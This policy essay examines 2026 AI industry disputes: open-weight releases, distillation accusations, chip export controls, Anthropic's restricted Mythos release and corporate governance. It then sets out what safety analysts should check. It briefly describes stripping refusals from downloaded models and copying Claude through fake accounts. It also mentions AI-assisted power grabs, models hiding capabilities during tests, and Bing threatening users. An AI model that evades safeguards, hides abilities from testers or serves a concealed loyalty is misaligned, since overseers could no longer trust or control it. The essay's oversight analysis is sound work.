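Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". He also believes many people in the industry are sincere about safety. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American developers began asking for a slowdown just as Chinese models undercut them on price. She too thinks their safety worries are real, alongside commercial ones.

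### What nobody can take back

The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse and ban accounts, but someone who has downloaded a model can avoid all three controls. People already remove models' tendency to refuse and share these "abliterated" copies on platforms including Hugging Face. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, points out that this lets a model answer questions it would have declined but does not make it more capable. The danger therefore depends on what the model could already do. A weak model without refusals is mostly a nuisance, but one that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous as long as anyone has a copy.

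Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. A company can study and adapt an open model to find its own security flaws, and thousands of outsiders can look for faults in the model that a closed developer's staff might miss. Closed models can also fail where nobody outside can see, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did in the July break-in.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei argues that defence is harder in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to produce even if all goes well. An argument for openness based on computer security therefore gives little support for openly releasing a model that is good at virology.

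### The letter for open models

By July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter opposing such restrictions (Fortune, 2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights after release but argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

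The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX then signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

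The letter did not require signatories to publish a model, so OpenAI could sign it and keep selling closed models without changing its business. Axios reported in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's support for the letter is compatible with those warnings if it objects only to the most dangerous models.

The letter's organisers have commercial interests too. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that Nvidia benefits when more people run AI on its chips, whoever made the model. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Free models do not undercut Meta's advertising business and may weaken rivals that depend on subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft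 with coordinating the letter. Microsoft rents out computers that can run any model, but it also owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it has an interest on both sides.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and admitted that one would protect American AI companies from competition. He thought a ban would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack. He asked instead for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

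His rejection of a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have shielded Anthropic most directly. His alternatives still burden many of the rivals that a ban would have affected. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, called the position defensible in principle but noted whose interests it serves.

A testing rule worded the same for every developer could still, in effect, ban open-weight models. If a model fails whenever users can remove its safeguards, every open-weight model fails, including harmless ones. A fairer test would measure how much damage someone could do with the model as released. Testers would remove an open model's safeguards and try to bypass a closed model's. Open models would still fail more often than closed models of equal ability, but only where that ability was dangerous.

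### The accusations of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and traced them to the companies through payment methods, internet addresses and other technical records.

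The number of exchanges says little without an estimate of the text they contained. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated text |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion tokens |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that the newsletter's author worked on, used 20 billion tokens for one stage of its training. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore took enough to improve their models noticeably, while the effect on DeepSeek, which Anthropic listed first, was probably negligible. Interconnects considers Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that copying is crucial to Chinese progress. The best models now learn largely by attempting tasks and being scored on the results, and another model's answers cannot replace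 that practice. Interconnects later signed the July letter, so it is not neutral, though its estimates use Anthropic's own counts.

The size of the effect matters because Anthropic used the accusation to defend export controls. If Chinese developers caught up through ingenuity despite having few chips, the controls look futile. Anthropic argued that they had caught up partly by copying American models, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips.

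A White House memo took up the charge in April, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider sanctions against them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the developers as concerned partly about safety and partly about losing customers to cheaper imitations.

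China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures. American companies also learn from other developers' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. This may not have broken any rules, since Moonshot publishes its models' weights, whereas Anthropic describes copying through fake accounts. A law against deceptive access would cover the fake accounts wherever the copier was based, while Huizenga's bill covers only two countries.

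Anthropic has since reported that it can prevent much of this copying itself. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new technical measures had cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent. These are the company's own figures. If the same reduction applied to the whole February total, copiers would still get between 2 and 40 billion tokens, and the top of that range is twice the size of the Olmo 3 set. They can also buy records of conversations from legitimate users. So there is still a case for a law, but it is weaker than it was in February.

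### Lobbying over chips

Three bills in Congress would tighten controls on what China can buy. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to support location checks. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and press allied countries to do the same. Supporters want to add both, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, but Senate leaders had no final agreement as of 12 November. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* that Anthropic has publicly backed all three. In September, Anthropic left a large technology trade group that was trying to soften the bills.

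Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it never releases. China makes few advanced chips, so he thinks it cannot overtake American developers without American chips.

OpenAI's support for export controls has been less steady. In March 2025 it told the Trump administration that it supported strict controls on China, but the federal framework it proposed in June 2026 had only one line on export controls and did not mention China. In October aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for the controls, according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). One lobbyist said this was because nobody wanted to challenge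 President Trump, who is close to Huang.

OpenAI also had reason to avoid offending Nvidia, a supplier that opposes the bills. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February. In August it agreed to provide all the chips for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. But on 12 November Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls.

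A company that mainly wants to win the race should always want its foreign rivals to be short of chips. OpenAI's quiet period fits power-seeking better, because silence protected its relations with the president and its most important supplier. Its renewed private support in November is harder to explain this way, though private support is less risky than a public campaign. Anthropic's consistent position fits both victory-seeking and concern for the public, because a chip shortage in China protects the company's lead and serves Amodei's stated aim.

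### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the company's most capable yet, with "a striking leap" in many test scores. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium, rather than putting the model on general sale. The members use Mythos to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure, and they share technical information and good practice.

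*The "Safety" Cartel* reports an argument from ProMarket, a journal of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that limiting Mythos to a consortium of Anthropic's chosen partners could break the Sherman Act. Suppose two security firms compete for a hospital's contract and only one belongs to the consortium. That firm can scan the hospital's systems with Mythos while the other has to use a weaker model, so the hospital will probably choose the member. The other firm would then lose the contract because of Anthropic's choice of partners, even if it has better engineers. The ProMarket analysis also noted that AI companies have a record of overstating risks to justify limiting access.

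This is incomplete as a legal claim because a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. The case would be much stronger if the members had agreed to keep competitors out.

The safety argument for a limited release is that a model which finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. A general release would have given both groups the model on the same day. A limited release gives defenders time to repair software before other developers, including open-weight ones, catch up. If Mozilla's estimate holds for finding flaws, defenders have about four months. The head start protects the public only if members use it to fix software that other people rely on, and repairs to widely used programs also protect non-members.

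### Three questions that leave motive out

A competitor, a regulator or a voter can judge proposals like these without deciding who is sincere. Antitrust courts already work in a similar way. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that the rule of reason does not require proof that a safety rationale is false. Three questions address most of what matters in judging such proposals.

1. Does independent evidence support the risk? The best evidence comes from people with nothing to gain, or with an interest on the other side.
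2. Would the rule also bind the company that proposes it?
3. Would a less exclusionary rule give the same protection?

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models does badly on the last two. Closed developers would lose nothing from it, and mandatory testing would do more to address dangerous models while keeping harmless ones available. The Chip Security Act and Glasswing are harder to judge.

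**The Chip Security Act.** There is good evidence that chip shortages slow Chinese developers. Interconnects, which favours open models, argues that limiting chip sales would have far more effect than limiting copying. But it argues that smuggling tens of thousands of chips is difficult, so the Act's location checks may catch less than Amodei's claim of "rampant smuggling" implies.

Slower Chinese progress is less certain to make the world safer. Chinese companies work on safety too, and ByteDance recently set up a team for it. OpenAI argues that a lead in chips would let American developers set a responsible pace, but this is true only if they use the time the lead gives them. Anthropic promises in its safety framework to delay when no competitor is close, so a wider lead would make that promise more likely to apply. OpenAI's framework contains no similar promise.

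The act would hardly restrict its supporters. It would affect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly where they use data centres outside the United States, while its costs would fall on foreign buyers and on chipmakers, whose trade association has complained about them. On the third question, the act does better than the alternatives because it lets lawful sales continue and checks where the chips go, whereas the MATCH Act would cut off machines and servicing. Congress could correct the imbalance by requiring American developers to report their largest training runs, which would bring them under some scrutiny too.

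**Project Glasswing.** Anthropic's system card is the seller's own account, so it cannot settle whether Mythos was too dangerous to sell. The later break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic are more persuasive. They involved other models and faulty test environments, but they show that the danger Anthropic described in April was not a sales pitch. A limited release was therefore reasonable, at least for a few months.

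The restriction partly bound Anthropic, which gave up sales to everyone outside the consortium but could still use the model for its own research.

Glasswing is weakest on the third question. Anthropic could get the same protection while excluding fewer people if it published the conditions for joining, admitted any defender that met them, including firms that compete with existing members, and let an outside body hear appeals. It could also commit to reviewing the restriction on a set date. Four months after launch would be sensible, because by then attackers might have an open-weight model of similar ability while defenders outside the consortium were still waiting for Mythos.

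## What a safety analysis should examine when the developer also makes the rules

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own that Mythos was too dangerous for general sale. A safety analyst checking a decision like this would normally start by examining what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. But the decision also depended on who chose the tests, who saw the results and who could have overruled the company, which an analyst can't learn by testing the model.

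### What tests of a model take on trust

An analyst usually begins with the model's capabilities, because they determine how strong its safeguards must be. A model that cannot break into computer networks, for example, needs few safeguards against hacking. To check this, testers might take a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and ask it to break into a practice network. They then study the model's behaviour, such as whether it hides mistakes or exceeds its instructions, and try to defeat its safeguards.

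Even a competent safety analysis assumes that the developer set its thresholds without regard to its release plans. Suppose a developer decides in January that a score of 60 on a test of biological knowledge calls for stronger safeguards. In June its new model scores 63. The developer concludes that the test exaggerates the danger and raises the threshold to 70. It may be right, but the new threshold permits a release that the old one would have delayed, and an analyst who reads only the final report will see a model seven points below the threshold.

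The analysis also assumes that the developer reports unfavourable results and that someone who sees them can stop the launch. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes how the people responsible for ethical review can lose their influence while keeping their titles. Their company can give them less time, treat their findings as advice, or divide responsibility among its legal, security and product teams until nobody can refuse. He distinguishes this from "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical language mainly for its image.

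Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. All four face strong competition, so his study cannot show that competition caused the problems. It does give an analyst specific things to check, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors suggests they are worth checking.

### Timing, if the company wants to win

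If a developer mainly wants to reach AGI first, slow safety work is most at risk. For example, if testers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model on each day of testing, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding it within 20 days, but only a 52 per cent chance within seven.

A shorter test therefore makes a clean result less reassuring. If the chance of such a flaw was 50 per cent before testing, a clean result lowers it to 11 per cent after 20 days of testing, but only to 32 per cent after seven. A report that testers found no flaw means little unless it also states how long they tested and confirms that they had the version the company released.

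Analysts should also compare the date of any change to a threshold with the date staff first saw the new model's results. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but a revision that staff proposed after a model failed deserves more suspicion than one they proposed before testing began.

Developers use new models in their own research before selling them, so the danger can begin before the launch date. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on such an unreleased model. Rather than rely on the launch date, an analyst should find out when staff first let a model run code or use the internet, and which tests it had passed by then. A company intent on winning might willingly delay a release while the model helps build its successor.

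Promises of resources need timetables, and OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team had none that outsiders could check. A developer could publish how much it promised and how much it delivered each quarter without revealing what its safety researchers were working on.

### Control, if the company wants power

If a developer mainly wants power, a model that works perfectly can still be dangerous. A model that follows its instructions, stays within its authorised scope and never deceives its user would pass most safety tests. Those qualities would also make it useful to someone trying to seize control of a government.

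In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, set out how a few people could use AI to take power. Coups have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse to help, but AI systems that can do their work might not refuse. The researchers worried about AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems secretly trained to serve someone, and small groups with exclusive access to abilities such as advanced hacking or military planning.

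There is no known case of this, and present models could not run a government. But that ability might first appear inside a frontier developer, where outsiders would be slow to notice it. An insider would not need the company's support to use it. Even a chief executive with sincere motives could employ, or be succeeded by, someone without them.

Most of the relevant evidence is ordinary security information. An analyst can ask how many people may use the strongest model without its safeguards, whether the system logs their requests, and whether they can delete the logs. Changing a model's training should require approval from at least two people who do not report to each other. Testers can also check the model for hidden loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one.

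Wider access would reduce the danger from insiders but increase the danger from everyone else. Giving auditors access to the logs would be safer than giving more people access to the model.

A company also gains power when regulators depend on it for information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that regulators may not know that a dangerous model exists, or may have no meaningful access to it. A duty to report incidents reduces this problem, but its value depends on the definition of a "serious incident". For example, if the definition covers only harm that has already happened, an agent that nearly escapes might not count.

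Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give another reason the information may not exist. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's worried email can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may have no record of those dangers to show a regulator. A legal duty to document risks would change the incentive, particularly if courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors.

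### Questions and who can answer them

An analyst who doesn't know which explanation fits a company can use both sets of questions.

| Question | Observable evidence | Who holds it | Most urgent if the company seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did testers have enough time with the released version? | Test logs and model versions | Developer and outside testers | Victory |
| Did a threshold change after a bad result? | Dated drafts, policies and test scores | Public for final policies; developer for the rest | Victory |
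| When did staff start using the model, and for what? | Records of access and tool use | Developer | Victory |
| Did safety teams get the resources they were promised? | Quarterly computing and staffing figures | Developer | Victory |
| Who can use the strongest model without safeguards? | Access lists and tamper-proof logs | Developer | Power |
| Who gets early or exclusive access? | Contracts and admission criteria | Developer and its partners | Power |
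| Can a regulator check the company's claims? | Unredacted reports and independent tests | Developer and regulator | Power |
| Who can stop a release or dismiss the people who approve it? | Share terms, company rules and board minutes | Public for share terms; board for minutes | Either |

The developer holds most of this evidence, so an analyst can see it only if the developer agrees or the law requires disclosure. Casper and colleagues list 15 duties that would help, including registering models, reporting computing use, commissioning independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. None of these duties requires agreement on which risks are greatest. In February 2025, the researchers checked the rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States. None fully required independent assessments, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly required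 them. American states have since added some of the 15 duties, including the audits in Illinois.

### Can a board or a trust say no?

OpenAI and Anthropic both created unusual company structures to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure. OpenAI's structure was tested in November 2023, when the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. These directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI staff, many of whom owned valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was reinstated within five days. Of the three directors who had dismissed him and were still on the board, two resigned.

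OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive but could not keep the company running without its staff. This is strong evidence that formal control has limits. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because the directors said they had lost confidence in Altman, not that a particular model was dangerous. Employees might have reacted differently to a documented risk.

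OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. But at the time, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so a delay that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less money for charity.

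The agreements may change. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation and OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreements. Such a request would be a useful test of whether the officials would give up a safeguard because investors disliked it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. Anthropic acknowledges that this status does not make directors directly accountable to the public. The company is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the public purpose. It has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, according to experts in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help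 humanity* (2026) found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in Anthropic's prospectus, along with a warning that the company might not achieve that purpose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to provide more accountability. Its trustees can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the board's seats. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to choose directors willing to do so.

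The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, wrote in a forum comment that the trust "kinda" elects most of the board. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled summary of news reports, this director cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

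If the board split three against three over a release, the seventh director would decide, and the founders could have blocked that director's appointment. The founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and so knows an industry in which regulators can refuse a product.

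Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders. Each stake is worth at least $20 billion at the offer price. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10 per cent, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have promised to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, which would bring the personal loss closer to $400 million.

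This structure protects the founders from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from the founders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports a warning in the filing that the arrangement could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests. That is reassuring if the main danger is investors pressing for the next model quickly, but much less so if the danger is that the founders race to win or that one of them misuses the technology. An analyst would learn most from a case in which the trust or its directors opposed management over a release, but no such case seems to be public.

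### How companies influence the evidence

An analyst should also ask where research on AI risk comes from. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use protective technology to influence the law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described software as a way to reduce the burden of law. Some technologies help a company avoid an existing rule. For example, a company that trains a model on artificial data can argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person. Other technologies help a company get a more favourable rule.

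Yew and Judge put safety testing in the second group. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary frameworks but too new to support laws. In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific while lawmakers wait for the research to mature.

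Yew and Judge make a similar point about alignment. When companies emphasise that one AI system can supervise another, legislators may overlook the people who still do much of the work, and courts may find it harder to decide who is responsible for a failure.

These claims are about what safety research can be used for, and Yew and Judge do not argue that it is useless. Their evidence is largely companies' statements set beside later policy, so it seldom shows that a statement changed a law. Anthropic also later supported giving government the power to block dangerous models while the science was still immature, which complicates their account. The contradiction they identify is still useful to an analyst. If a company considers a test good enough to rely on when it releases a model, it needs a better reason than immature science to keep regulators from relying on that test.

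Casper and colleagues respond to a related argument, that governments should wait for strong evidence before they regulate. They say the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on accidents that have not happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had nine successful launches before it broke apart on its tenth.

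They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The article later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it still didn't name them. Readers should have had that information, though its absence does not make the article wrong, and the finding did not involve the other 12 authors.

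The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. The 17 authors wanted strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they think uncertainty strengthens the case for rules about records, reports and testing, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Companies might object that this information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, as supporters of evidence-based policy want.

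### Three objections to a wider analysis

Nobody can observe a company's motives, but the questions in the table are about dates, permissions and powers. An analyst uses the two explanations only to decide where to look first. If she suspects a race when the company is really protecting its influence, she will get to the access logs later than she should have, but her findings about the shortened tests will still be correct.

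A company can also lose credibility without bad motives. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht reviewed several of Anthropic's decisions in 2025 and thought that well-meaning people had made each one on its merits. But he warned that sceptics would discount the company's findings about risk because it also campaigned for regulation. Anthropic would then have a reason to publish even more alarming findings to compensate. He suggested that it withdraw from some political disputes to remain a trusted source. Letting outsiders reproduce its findings would address the same problem without requiring the company to stay silent.

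The second objection is that analysts, funders and critics have interests too. Researchers build careers on finding problems, and evaluation groups need grants. Yew and Judge both had posts at a Berkeley centre that studies the dangers of AI and has its own view on the subject. All of them should disclose their financial interests and affiliations, as Casper and colleagues ask others to do. But the National Academies' test of a conflict's severity includes how much discretion a person has. It is reasonable to examine developers more closely because a developer that understates a risk can also release the model, whereas a professor who exaggerates one can mislead readers but doesn't control the release.

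The third objection, that attention to motive can distract from the technical risk, is the most serious in practice. Pointing to a company's share price is much quicker than testing its model. Yew and Judge deliberately leave aside whether the techniques they discuss work, which is fine in a study of lobbying but would be a bad omission in a safety review. A regulator who dismissed every warning from a company about to sell shares could miss a real danger.

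The best protection against a developer's conflict of interest is to do the technical work first, and then ask which conclusions would change if the developer had been careless or dishonest. If independent testers try for a month and elicit almost no knowledge of virology from a model, the developer's reasons for choosing its biological threshold hardly matter. The developer's incentives matter very much if the model can provide a great deal of that knowledge and only the developer has tested its safeguards.

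### A release argument that needs less trust

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with advanced knowledge of biology and gives four reasons why the release is safe. Its tests put the model below the threshold the developer set for helping a novice make a weapon, and its filters block dangerous requests. It will withdraw the model if it learns of a serious problem, and its leaders have reviewed and approved the release. All four could be true, but each relies on the developer's good faith.

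| The developer's reason | What a reader has to trust | The rewritten reason | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below our threshold | That the threshold came before the results | We filed the threshold and test plan with a regulator before testing. Testers we did not choose examined the released version and published every result | A later change to the threshold, a missing result or a different version |
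| Our filters work | That our staff tried hard to defeat them | Outside specialists had 30 days and cash rewards for defeating the filters, and we fixed every weakness they found | A weakness that still works |
| We will withdraw the model if necessary | That we will notice a problem and act | If anyone confirms that the model gave usable weapon instructions, we must disable its biology functions within 24 hours | A confirmed case without a shutdown |
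| Our leaders approved the release | That they would refuse a dangerous one | A safety officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, and whose pay does not depend on sales, gave written consent | Missing consent, or evidence of pressure from a protected whistleblower |

The first row requires the developer to show that the testers and the public have the same model. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change, and file it before testing starts. The regulator can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the developer's servers. The fingerprint does not cover filters or the hidden instructions that the developer gives the model, so the developer would need to file those separately.

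If a reader is 90 per cent confident in each of the four original reasons, and the reasons are independent, the chance that all four are sound is about 66 per cent. If outside checks raise confidence in each of the first three to 99 per cent, that chance rises to about 87 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the fourth reason, so the developer should next strengthen the safety officer's independence rather than run another round of tests.

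Even the rewritten version depends on some trust. The testers might lack skill, or the model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. The tests might also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's large randomised trial was. In the original version, the developer's leaders would then decide whether to go ahead. The rewritten version should state in advance what happens if the tests are inconclusive. For example, the developer could release the model without its biology functions and restore them only when the outside testers and the safety officer agree that the evidence is good enough.
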